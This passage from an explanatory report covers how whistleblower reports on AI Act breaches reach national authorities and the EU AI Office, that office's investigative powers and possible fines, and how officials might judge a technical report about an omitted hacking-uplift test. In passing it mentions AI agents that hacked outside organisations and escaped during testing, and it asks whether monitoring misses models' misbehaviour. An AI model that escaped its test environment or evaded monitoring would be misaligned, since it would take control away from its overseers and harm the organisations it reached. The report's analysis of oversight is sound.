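In Ireland, the regulators themselves receive most reports. Irish whistleblower law lists "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, and describes the matters each one handles. The country named some 15 authorities for the AI Act, and in September 2025 its government declared that Ireland was among the few states fully ready to enforce the rules, according to Euronews (2025). In June 2026, however, Cullen International still listed Ireland among the countries with a pending bill to define the authorities' powers and set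 penalties. Ireland also planned to open a National AI Office by August 2026 to coordinate the 15 authorities and replace the enterprise minister as single point of contact.

The two Irish lists need to match in detail, because a worker must reasonably believe that the wrongdoing falls within the matters for which the regulator is listed. If the list describes a regulator's work on consumer law but not on AI, the HR assistant might pick the right body and still not meet this condition. The Protected Disclosures Commissioner is a sensible choice for anyone in doubt, since the job includes finding the right recipient.

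In the Netherlands, the list of AI Act supervisors only partly overlaps with the list of authorities that receive whistleblower reports. A draft law of April 2026 would have the Data Protection Authority and the Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) coordinate supervision, with the RDI as single point of contact. The whistleblower law of 2023 listed the Data Protection Authority as a recipient of reports but not the RDI. An insider whose case belonged to the RDI would therefore have had to start elsewhere, for instance with the House for Whistleblowers, which gives advice and receives reports.

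In France, the proposed coordinator for AI is the Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control. The decree already lists it, but for consumer protection and product safety. The same officials may therefore do both jobs, though no one planned this. An insider who can't tell which authority to contact can write to the Defender of Rights, an independent ombudsman.

The best arrangement depends on how much the whistleblower knows. A regulator that does both jobs is faster, and fewer people see the report. But this only works if the report reaches the right regulator, and an HR assistant can hardly be expected to choose correctly from 15. A general office gives her a single address and staff whose job is to protect identities, but it adds a step.

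### Sending a case up to the AI Office

The call centre case is for national authorities, but national offices will also receive reports that the AI Office in Brussels should handle. Suppose a company in Munich has built an image generator on its own general-purpose model, and the generator readily produces the sexual images that the Act now bans. An employee knows that management rejected a filter, but he doesn't know that only the AI Office can enforce the ban against this company. On Monday 7 December 2026 he reports this to the Federal Office of Justice, which passes the report to the Bundesnetzagentur.

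The Bundesnetzagentur can send the case to the AI Office in two ways, both added by the Digital Omnibus on AI. It can make a formal request under Article 75(2a), which requires "well-founded and sufficient reasons" and must get an answer within four months. It can also use Article 75a(2), which requires only "reason to suspect" a breach but sets no deadline for the AI Office to reply.

A national authority may find it hard to meet the higher standard. The AI Office has exclusive competence, so the Bundesnetzagentur can't investigate the company to gather more evidence unless the AI Office asks it to do so on the office's behalf, which Article 75a(5) allows. Until then, its reasons come mostly from the employee's report. The agency can probably make a formal request if he included the date of the meeting where management rejected the filter and a few test results, but it might have to use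 the weaker route or do nothing if he wrote only that the company "doesn't care about safety".

The table adds up the longest waits, assuming that the agency makes a formal request.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Office of Justice acknowledges the report | 7 days | 14 December 2026 |
| It gives feedback and hands over the case | 6 months for feedback in a justified case; "reasonable time" for the handover | 7 June 2027 |
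| The Bundesnetzagentur sends its request | None | 7 June 2027, if it does so the same day |
| The AI Office says whether it intends to act | 4 months | 7 October 2027 |

In total, it could take ten months to find out whether an investigation will start. The wait could be shorter, because six months would be an unreasonably long time to forward a report, or longer, because the Bundesnetzagentur could need weeks or months to write its request. In a country where the report passes through two authorities that each have six months for feedback, the total could reach sixteen months.

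If the employee had used the AI Office tool instead, he should have heard within 14 working days that the office was competent to handle his report and, in an ordinary case, received feedback by 7 March 2027.

The four-month answer goes to the single point of contact, not to the whistleblower. If the AI Office takes the case, it must keep the contact point informed about major developments and the outcome, without disclosing confidential information. Examples in the recitals of the amending law include decisions to open proceedings, impose a fine or take the system off the market. The whistleblower depends on the national authority to pass the outcome on, so he could wait a while to hear it.

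He might lose patience and want to go to the press. The directive would then protect him only if the authority had taken no "appropriate action" in time, and it is unclear whether forwarding a report counts. The authority could argue that forwarding was all it had the power to do. The employee could reply that the images are still appearing and nobody has questioned the company. He has a decent argument, but relying on it without a lawyer would be risky.

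This indirect route lets the whistleblower stay anonymous to the AI Office, since the formal request doesn't have to name him. But the Office's officials can't easily ask him anything. A question about the rejected filter and his answer would both have to pass through two German offices.

Reports about general-purpose models have no maximum waiting time, because requests under Article 88 have no deadline for an answer. A national office can help most by telling the whistleblower about the AI Office tool on the day the report arrives. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, already gives insiders a link to the tool, although it has no duty to do so.

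### How reports go astray

The most obvious failure occurs when a country has no market surveillance authority, as was the case in Austria in June 2026. A whistleblower there could report to the federal anti-corruption bureau, which receives external reports, but the bureau had no market surveillance authority to pass the case to. Nor could Austria send the AI Office a request under Article 75(2a), because the request has to come from a market surveillance authority and go through the single point of contact. In such a country, anyone whose case belongs to the AI Office should report to it directly.

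The HR assistant wouldn't have that option, but she could try the data protection authority, since recordings of people's voices and scores of their moods are personal data. This may be worth doing even where an AI authority exists. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, an article on a German privacy consultancy's blog, argues that data protection authorities usually matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur to companies that use AI. The consultancy has an interest in that view, but data protection law already applies in full, while the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

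Reports could also go to equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights. According to the Future of Life Institute, all 27 member states have named such authorities, from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. These authorities have a right to see documents that companies keep under the AI Act, but since July 2026 Article 77 has required them to request the documents through the market surveillance authority. Where there is no such authority, they can use only the powers they have under other laws.

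A general whistleblower office can wrongly close a report because its staff misunderstand it. These offices handle everything from food safety to public procurement, and the directive requires their staff to know how to handle reports but not to understand AI. An official who reads that "the new software marks people down for sounding tired" might take it for a workplace dispute and close the file. The assistant can reduce this risk by writing that the software infers emotions from voices at work and that Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits this. The official then only has to find out who enforces the AI Act.

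That can be difficult too when a country has many authorities. Finland's include the Energy Authority, the Medicines Agency and the transport and communications agency. Even in Germany, supervision is split between authorities, according to a newsletter from DZ-CP. If the call centre belongs to a bank, the financial supervisor might reasonably think that software for scoring staff has nothing to do with financial services, while another authority might reasonably assume that banks are the financial supervisor's business. The report could then go unhandled for months. Each transfer also gives more people a chance to work out who wrote it, so the assistant should ask which authority will receive the report before she agrees to the use of her name.

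Single points of contact should help people find the right authority. The Commission describes them as contacts for the public as well as for other authorities. A worker could ask one which body supervises emotion recognition at work, without naming her employer, and then take the answer to the whistleblower office.

Breaches that cross borders are harder to handle. Under EU data protection law, one national authority would normally lead such a case, but the AI Act has no general equivalent. If the same company uses the software in call centres in Madrid, Dublin and Lisbon, the Spanish, Irish and Portuguese authorities each supervise what happens in their own country. They must tell the Commission and each other about the measures they take, and they can propose joint investigations with the Commission.

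Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* page describes the German contact point as the only one for its counterparts in other countries. This system works well if every country has a counterpart. Authorities are still learning how to use it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states compared their experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices at an 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where national representatives coordinate.

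If the assistant works in Madrid, she should normally report in Spain, because Spanish law governs her protection from her employer. She should also mention the offices in Dublin and Lisbon and ask the Spanish authority to alert the Irish and Portuguese authorities. Otherwise Spain might order the company to switch the software off, and the company could lawfully tell the Spanish authority it had complied while still scoring people in Lisbon.

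## What can the AI Office do with a report?

The engineer's report of 1 September gives the AI Office a reason to ask questions but does not prove that her company broke the law. The company could reply that the twelfth test was faulty, that it used an older version of the model or that nobody ever ran it. Her account, like that of the informant in the steel tube cartel, needs supporting evidence, which officials have to find themselves.

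The AI Office can begin without contacting the company. The company sent the Office its report on the model on 10 July, so staff can compare the eleven tests in that report with the twelve on the engineer's list. After that, they need the company's own records. The Office's powers to get those records depend on whether the suspected breach concerns a model or an AI system.

### Powers over general-purpose models

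Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request the documentation a model provider must keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The provider must answer within the period set in the request, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows. Officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

Suppose they ask the engineer's employer for the results of every evaluation it ran on the model from May to July. The company has three options:

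- It hands over all twelve results and explains that it left one out because the test was faulty. Officials then have the file and can judge the explanation.
- It hands over eleven. Article 101 allows a fine for an incomplete answer, whether or not the company had to mention the twelfth test in July.
- It refuses to answer, which can also lead to a fine.

An incomplete answer would probably be the easiest breach to prove. Officials would only have to show that they had asked for the twelfth result, that it existed and that the company was at least careless in leaving it out. The engineer's copy of the file, or its exact location, could help them do that.

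Officials have to justify the breadth of a request like this one, because Article 78 limits them to data that is "strictly necessary". They could reasonably argue that they cannot check whether a list of tests is complete without seeing all the tests.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's July regulation on these proceedings allows access to source code, the hosting infrastructure and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Officials can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have.

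They can also make the company stop logging what they do with the model, if the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. They could then rerun the twelfth test without the company learning which test they chose, which would protect the engineer.

A rerun can show what the model can do now, but not what the company knew in July or why it left the result out. If the model turns out to be harmless, the original test may have been faulty, or the company may have retrained the model since. If the model does help amateurs break into computer networks, the omission is much harder for the company to explain.

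Article 93 covers corrective measures. The Commission may request that a provider:

- comply with Article 53 (documentation) or Article 54 (the duty of non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU);
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A provider that does not comply with a request risks a fine. The list in Article 93 does not mention compliance with Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the engineer's employer correct its documentation. If the company had skipped a risk assessment, however, the Commission would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern before it could request a remedy for the risk. It could still fine the company for skipping the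 assessment.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. A well-documented insider report might contribute a good deal to that finding.

To fine a provider under Article 101, the Commission must find that it acted "intentionally or negligently". The engineer's colleague, who was at the meeting about the report, could have better evidence of this than the engineer. If he heard a manager say that the result would delay the launch, that suggests intent. A company that never checked whether all its planned tests were in the report might be negligent even if nobody decided to hide anything.

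Before fining the company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the Commission instead closes the case, it can reopen it on learning, perhaps from an insider, that its decision rested on incomplete or misleading information.

### Powers over AI systems

Articles 75a to 75c, which the European Parliament and Council added in July, give the AI Office a different set of powers over AI systems in its remit. The Munich employee, for example, reported that management rejected a filter for an AI system, the company's image generator.

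The AI Office can ask the company for information by simple request or by binding decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, the answer must be correct and not misleading. The company must answer a binding decision, and the decision must warn it of fines for incomplete information. A binding decision therefore suits cases like this one, where the company might leave something out.

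Officials can also inspect the company's Munich office, where they can copy the minutes of the meeting about the filter, ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They can seal rooms and records. If the company obstructs them, the national authority has to help, with the police if necessary.

If German law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the judge may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach but may not demand information from the Office's case file. This limit gives the employee some protection, although an official who explains the grounds carelessly could still reveal his identity.

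The AI Office can order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess its compliance, so that evidence doesn't disappear before officials arrive. The company will learn from the order that officials are interested, so it makes sense to send it shortly before an inspection or together with a request for documents.

The AI Office has none of these inspection powers over models. The table compares the two sets.

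| What officials want to do | General-purpose models | AI systems in the AI Office's remit |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain documents | Binding request | Simple request or binding decision |
| Examine the technology | Evaluation, with access up to employee level | Order for access and explanations |
| Search premises and question staff there | No such power in Articles 91 to 93 | Yes, at premises in the EU |
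| Stop a company deleting evidence | No express power | Order to keep data and documents |
| Make a company's promises binding | Yes, on systemic risks | Yes |
| Take the product off the market | Yes | Yes |
| Impose daily penalties | No express power | Yes |

This is a serious weakness for reports like the engineer's. If her employer denies that the twelfth result exists, officials cannot search its offices for it. They can test the model and threaten a fine, but they depend heavily on the company's honesty and on whatever the engineer kept. Even the power to inspect would not solve the problem for American developers, since it covers only premises in the EU.

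Many model developers also make a chatbot, which is an AI system. Officials could inspect such a company over a suspected breach involving its chatbot and come across documents about the model. The Act lets them use what they collect for any of its purposes, including enforcing the rules on models. But they must state the subject of an inspection in advance, so they could not honestly use the chatbot as a pretext for investigating the model. The Commission must assess by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers, and inspections of model developers are an obvious subject for that assessment.

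A case about an AI system can end without a fine. Under Article 75b, the company can offer commitments, such as installing the filter it once rejected, and the AI Office can make them binding and drop the case. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks them, so an employee who sees that the company has quietly switched the filter off would have good reason to file a second report.

### How large could a fine be?

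The Act sets each maximum fine as a percentage of worldwide annual turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the percentage gives the higher amount.

| Breach | Limit | Maximum for this company |
|---|---|---|
| A model provider breaches its duties, or answers a request incompletely | 3% or €15 million | €300 million |
| An AI system breaks one of the Article 5 bans | 7% or €35 million | €700 million |
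| An AI system breaches another duty | 3% or €15 million | €300 million |
| A company gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about an AI system | 1% or €7.5 million | €100 million |

The engineer's employer could therefore be fined at most €300 million if it had this turnover. The fine for one missing test would probably be far lower, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also take into account commitments the company made under the Code of Practice.

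Daily penalties come on top for AI systems. The AI Office can impose them on a company that resists an inspection, ignores a binding decision or breaks its commitments. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover. This company takes in about €27.4 million a day, so it would pay up to €1.37 million for each day of delay, and after 219 days it would have paid €300 million. (The clause is badly worded and could be taken to mean 5% of annual turnover per day. That would be €500 million a day, which can't be what the legislators meant.)

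The maximum fine for a small company depends heavily on which article applies. Article 99 limits fines for small companies to a percentage of turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is lower. For most breaches involving an AI system, a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined up to 3%, or €600,000. Article 101 has no lower limit for small companies, so if the start-up develops a general-purpose model, the maximum is €15 million, three quarters of its annual turnover. Fines have to be proportionate, so the Commission would be unlikely to impose one that large.

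The low maximum fine for misleading answers about AI systems gives companies an incentive to hide evidence. If the €10 billion company has broken one of the bans and admits it, it risks a fine of €700 million. If it hides the evidence and officials find out, it risks €800 million, assuming the AI Office can add the two fines together. On these figures, hiding the evidence leads to a lower expected fine unless the chance of discovery is above 87.5% (700 divided by 800). Real companies also worry about their reputations, and the AI Office may lower the fine for those that cooperate. Still, the size of the fine does little here to discourage concealment, and the chance that an employee will talk could do much more.

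### Does the AI Office have to act on a report?

The AI Office probably doesn't have to investigate a whistleblower report. Under Article 75a(2), it "may" start an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach by the provider or deployer of a system in its remit. It can use its powers "on its own initiative or following a complaint received pursuant to Article 85". The article does not mention whistleblower reports.

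Officials can still use such a report as a reason to act on their own initiative. But the omission leaves whistleblowers, who have only the voluntary promise of feedback, with fewer rights than others who bring information to the AI Office. Authorities must take Article 85 complaints into account. A downstream provider whose complaint led to proceedings can comment before the Commission closes them, and a national authority that makes a formal request gets an answer within four months.

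The employee in Munich could also file an Article 85 complaint, but he would have to give his name and could not insist on an investigation. That seems a poor option while he still works at the company.

Arguably, the AI Office must sometimes act. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority "shall" evaluate an AI system if it has "sufficient reason" to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Office needs all the "powers and responsibilities" of such an authority for the systems it supervises. On this view, a convincing report about the image generator would oblige the AI Office to evaluate the generator.

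However, recitals are not binding, and Article 75a gives the AI Office only the "powers" of a market surveillance authority. The heading of Article 79 also refers to a procedure "at national level". A court could rule either way, but the word "may" in Article 75a(2) makes a general duty to investigate unlikely.

For models, nobody can argue that the Commission must act on a report, because Articles 91 to 93 use "may" throughout. The Commission is free to do nothing even when the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, formally warns of a systemic risk.

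The AI Office has the most freedom when a whistleblower's report arrives, and less later in the case. If it finds that a company's AI system breaks the rules, it must adopt a decision saying so. It must also adopt a decision if it ends an investigation for lack of grounds.

There are good reasons for this freedom. The AI Office has limited staff, with 36 people in its model evaluation unit in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and if every report triggered an investigation, an angry former employee could tie up the unit for months. A duty to act quickly could also expose whistleblowers, since a company that received a request two weeks after an engineer resigned would suspect the engineer. With discretion, officials can wait and include the question in a wider inquiry.

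The main argument against it is that nobody outside can tell why a report led to no action. The evidence may have been weak, or the case may have been politically inconvenient. The Commission regulates AI while also seeking a global agreement on it, and has so far failed to persuade the Trump administration, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. A fine for a large American developer could complicate those talks. There is no evidence that such concerns have stopped a case, but the engineer could not find out if they had stopped hers.

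EU competition law offers a reasonable compromise. It lets the Commission set its own priorities but requires it to examine formal complaints carefully and give reasons when it rejects them. If the AI Office owed whistleblowers a similar duty, it could still choose its cases but would find it harder to ignore a strong report.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. By 9 October, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny.

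Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

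None of these accounts links the requests to a report from an insider. Both companies had disclosed the incidents, so officials did not need such a report to learn of them. An insider may still have helped officials since the disclosures.

In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, The Future Society and two other organisations called on the Commission to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU must be able to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

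### Which answers could an insider check?

The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show where insiders could help with that verification. Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur lists four subjects the questions covered. The table pairs each subject with things an employee might know.

| What the Commission wants to know | What an insider might know |
|---|---|
| How many incidents happened | Whether the company recorded other escapes as ordinary software faults |
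| Where the EU was affected | Which outside servers the agents contacted, if the insider has seen the logs |
| How the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices | Whether staff follow the new rules, and whether test environments can still reach the internet |
| Whether new models are technically harder to monitor | How often internal monitoring missed misbehaviour in tests |

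Insiders could probably help most with the question about changed practices. A company can send the Commission a new security policy that reads well, while the people who run the tests know that staff ignore it when a deadline approaches. Insiders are less likely to know where the EU was affected, since a European organisation that suffered an attack may have better records of it.

The number of incidents depends on what counts as an incident. Suppose a company reports two and an employee reports five. The company may have lied, or may have counted only cases in which an agent reached another organisation's computers. The employee's report would be much more useful if it described each of the other three incidents and how the company had classified it.

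Few employees will see what their company told the Commission, so they may not know that an answer was false. They can still report the facts, and officials can compare them with the company's answers. The Commission has made the subjects of its questions public, so an engineer who reads about them may realise that something she considered routine is what officials are looking for.

An insider could also help to settle whether the AI Act covers the incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute this because both incidents happened during testing, which the Act excludes before a model reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment.

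Whether the Act covers the test may depend largely on whether the version of each model that escaped was already on sale in the EU that day. If it was, the exclusion is much harder to rely on. Someone who worked on the test would probably know the version and the date, but reporting them would be a legal risk, because the Whistleblower Directive might not protect her if the Act turned out not to cover the test.

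## Can the recipients judge a technical report?

Suppose the AI Office has obtained the file on the twelfth test, and someone has to work out what it means. According to the file, the company asked 40 volunteers with no hacking experience to break into a practice network between 3 and 5 June. Nine of the 20 who could use the new model succeeded, compared with three of the 20 who had only a search engine.

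This looks bad for the company, but the AI Office has to answer several questions before it can call the omission a breach.

| Question | Skill needed | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model did the volunteers use? | Knowledge of how developers train and release models | Version numbers in the test logs, and the release records |
| Was the test valid? | Statistics, experimental design and hacking | Transcripts of the volunteers' sessions, and a copy of the practice network |
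| Did the omission matter? | Risk assessment | The company's safety framework and its risk assessment for this model |
| Which duty did it breach? | Law | The technical documentation, compared with the report of 10 July |
| Can the released model do the same? | Running evaluations | Access to the released model and, ideally, the June version |

Developers often test a model before training it to refuse harmful requests, because they want to know what it could do if somebody got around its safeguards. If the June version had not yet had this training, the company might say that the test is irrelevant because the released model refuses to help hackers. An official who didn't know why developers run such tests might accept this excuse instead of asking how hard the refusals are to get around.

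Validity is harder to judge. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 4% of the time. But the company ran twelve tests, and if the model were harmless and the tests independent, the chance that at least one would look this bad is about 39% (1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 0.39). The company can therefore reasonably argue that the result was a fluke. That would justify reporting all twelve results with a caveat, but not leaving one out. Groups of 20 are also small enough to miss a real effect, so the other eleven results may be less reassuring than they look.

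Somebody who understands hacking has to read the transcripts to judge whether the practice network was a fair test, because statistics can't show this. For example, a guide to breaking into that network may already have been online, and the model may have memorised it. The volunteers would then have copied an answer, and their success would be poor evidence about networks the model had never seen.

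How much the omission matters depends partly on the company's own rules. Suppose its safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model raises beginners' success rate by 20 percentage points. The gap in the twelfth test was 30 points (45% minus 15%), so leaving it out may have let the company avoid those safeguards. If the threshold were 50 points, the omission would matter much less.

The report of 10 July is a commitment under the voluntary Code of Practice, so an incomplete report does not automatically breach the AI Act. A lawyer has to check whether the result appears in the technical documentation that Article 53 requires or in the records of adversarial testing under Article 55. If it does, the engineer may be right that the report is incomplete but wrong that the Act was breached.

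Finally, officials could test the released model themselves. A full repeat would need another 40 beginners. Letting the model attack the practice network on its own would be quicker, but would not measure how much the model helps a person.

### Two ways to get it wrong

The engineer could be honest but mistaken. Perhaps a colleague discovered that the organisers had left a default password on the machines the model group attacked. The company then repeated the test with more volunteers, found no difference, and reported the repeat together with the eleventh test, which used the same network. By then the engineer had moved to another project. An official who only counts tests would find twelve on the list and eleven in the report, and might spend months investigating a breach that never happened. A specialist could probably find the explanation in a few days by comparing dates and logs.

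The AI Office could also dismiss the engineer's report even though she is right. Suppose the company sends a ten-page memo confidently claiming that the test was "contaminated". The transcripts show no contamination, but they cover 40 people over three days, and nobody at the AI Office has time to read them. The official finds the memo plausible and closes the file.

A recipient without enough expertise seems more likely to dismiss a valid report than to fine a company wrongly. The company can challenge a fine in court, and officials would have to defend it against a company that has more specialists than the AI Office and knows its own test better. They are unlikely to have to defend closing a file, and the engineer who sent the report may learn only that they found no sign of a breach.

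### Who at the AI Office could do the work?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, but most do not examine models. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists one unit for AI safety, one for regulation and compliance, and four that mostly promote AI, for instance in robotics and health.

The engineer's file would go to the AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen said in June that the unit had over 40 people, while Stan reported on 28 July that the unit that evaluates models had 36. These are presumably two counts of the same people, since the AI Office has no separate evaluation unit. In late September the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

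*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 had joined the safety unit, the unit would have roughly doubled in size, which doesn't fit the September figure. They may have gone to other units or not started yet, or "38" may have been another count of the existing team.

Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament, which Agence Europe reported. That expertise is relevant to the engineer's report, which is about hacking. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. If the twelfth test had been about growing a dangerous virus, the AI Office would probably have had to seek help elsewhere.

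Whistleblower reports alone should not overwhelm 36 people. If about 30 arrived each year, as with the tool for the Digital Markets Act, and ten of them each needed two specialists for six weeks, they would take 120 weeks of work a year, or fewer than three full-time jobs. But the same people have to follow every model with systemic risk. With 15 providers, there would be two to three staff members per provider. If hundreds of models crossed the threshold, each staff member would have several models to watch. The engineer's file might then have to wait while staff dealt with an incident that was already in the newspapers.

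The AI Office took a long time to fill its senior technical posts. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the job of head of AI safety was vacant from June 2024 until Delescluse's appointment in December 2025. He had two decades of experience in digital policy, which is useful for running an enforcement unit but is different from experience testing models.

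The AI Office still had no lead scientific adviser at that point. Euronews had reported in May 2025 that the adviser would work closely with the safety unit. Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, now holds the post and will support the office's scientific assessment of models, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. His field is verification, which involves working out what one can rigorously conclude about systems that behave partly at random. This is good training for judging whether a test supports a claim, but one adviser cannot read all the transcripts.

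### Contractors and the scientific panel

The AI Office also pays outsiders to assess models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the Office's tender for this work was worth €9.08 million and had six lots. Five lots each covered one type of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks.

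FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes three years of work on risk scenarios, thresholds, evaluation tools and adversarial testing. The group's partners include SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, so the group can supply biologists the AI Office may not have on staff.

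The AI Office would need the contractor for cyber offence to help judge the engineer's report. If the budget were split equally among the six lots and each lasted three years, each would get about €500,000 a year. That pays for a few specialists, who also have to develop tests and keep up with new models. Repeating one company's test could use up a noticeable share of that money.

The scientific panel is larger. In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts for two-year terms, with experience in fields such as frontier AI and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's remit includes evaluation methods. Its members include Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo of the University of Cambridge, who study how to measure what AI systems can do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also of Cambridge, chairs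 the panel.

The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. The panel can also act on its own initiative. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level;
- a model meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

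The alert must identify a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

An alert warns about a dangerous model, not incomplete paperwork, so the missing test would not justify one by itself. The nine beginners' success might, especially if other evidence pointed the same way. If the panel needs information from the company, it can ask the Commission to request it.

The Act gives whistleblowers no dedicated channel to the panel. If the engineer emailed a member she knew and her employer found out, the Whistleblower Directive might not protect her, because panel members are advisers, not an authority that receives external reports.

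### Can the intake staff consult an expert without exposing her?

The three people who receive reports need to judge early whether a technical claim is plausible. AIWI calls the channel "expert-staffed" but doesn't describe their qualifications. They may know a great deal about protecting sources but very little about hacking tests.

The recipients could ask a colleague in the safety unit, if the AI Office's internal limits on access allow it. A contractor or panel member is a third party, so the AI Office needs the engineer's consent before it shares anything that identifies her. Removing her name would not be enough, because an expert might still recognise her from the test. Experts who help to apply the AI Act must keep information confidential, but they could still learn who she is.

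The staff can get help fairly safely in two ways. They can ask experts a general question that doesn't identify the company or the engineer, such as how often luck would produce a gap of nine to three between groups of 20. Or the AI Office can first ask the company for all its test results from May to July and then show the experts the company's copy. The experts would not need to know that there was a whistleblower.

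The second method gives the experts much more to work with, but officials have to decide whether the report deserves a formal request before the experts have seen any of the evidence. At least one of the report's first readers therefore needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a good lead.

Article 75a(7), which the European Union added to the Act in July, lets the AI Office appoint outside experts and borrow investigators from national authorities when it monitors AI systems. The Office must share information from this monitoring with the relevant authorities in the member states, so more people may see what the experts find. The employee in Munich who reported the rejected filter should therefore ask officials to keep his report separate from anything they give the experts.

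### What national authorities need to know

National authorities will not often have to judge a test like the engineer's, but their cases can still be technical, as with the HR assistant's report about software that scores how cheerful call centre staff sound.

The seller might reply that its software measures "vocal energy", not emotion. This could be a sound defence, because the Act's recitals say that physical states such as tiredness are not emotions, and that detecting a raised voice is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. An official therefore has to find out what the software actually does.

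The best evidence is probably in the training data. If the developers paid people to label thousands of recordings as "happy", "bored" or "annoyed" and trained the software to predict those labels, the software infers emotions, even if the seller calls the score something else. The official could also ask a well-rested actor to read the same sentence in a cheerful voice and a gloomy one, at the same volume and speed. Energy would not easily explain a large difference between the two scores.

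Judging the HR assistant's report takes some knowledge of machine learning and speech, but much less than judging the engineer's. It can fail in the same two ways. An official might take the word "energy" at face value and close a justified report. Or the HR assistant might be wrong because the software measures only volume and speaking speed, and a manager typed "cheerfulness" above the column in a spreadsheet. Even that is debatable, since the manager is using the numbers to infer an emotion.

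Article 70(3) of the AI Act sets a high standard for the authorities that deal with such cases. They must have enough permanent staff whose expertise includes all of the following:

- an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing;
- data protection and cybersecurity;
- fundamental rights;
- health and safety risks;
- existing standards and legal requirements.

No single person is likely to know all this well, so even a small country needs a team. Member states must review their authorities' needs every year. Every two years, they must also report to the Commission on whether the authorities have adequate money and staff. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025, when most countries had not yet named their authorities. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, but the Act does not require anyone to publish them. A whistleblower may therefore be unable to find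 out whether an authority employs anyone who can understand her evidence.

The digital rights group epicenter.works warned in 2025 that authorities without powers and good resources cannot carry out their legal responsibilities. The July amendments have added to the authorities' work by requiring them to help the AI Office with its investigations where necessary.

An authority that lacks a specialist can ask the scientific panel, which advises national authorities as well as the AI Office, but it may have to pay the experts' fees. The amendments set these fees at the rate the Commission pays, which makes the cost more predictable, but they provide no funding to cover it.

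The EU has also planned shared testing facilities. A 2024 funding call, reproduced by DevelopmentAid, sought testing tools and training material for market surveillance authorities, to prepare for facilities that could check AI systems for them. In the HR assistant's case, a shared laboratory for speech software makes more sense than 27 national ones. But a national official would still have to recognise that a report needed testing before sending anything there.

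### The dispute over resources

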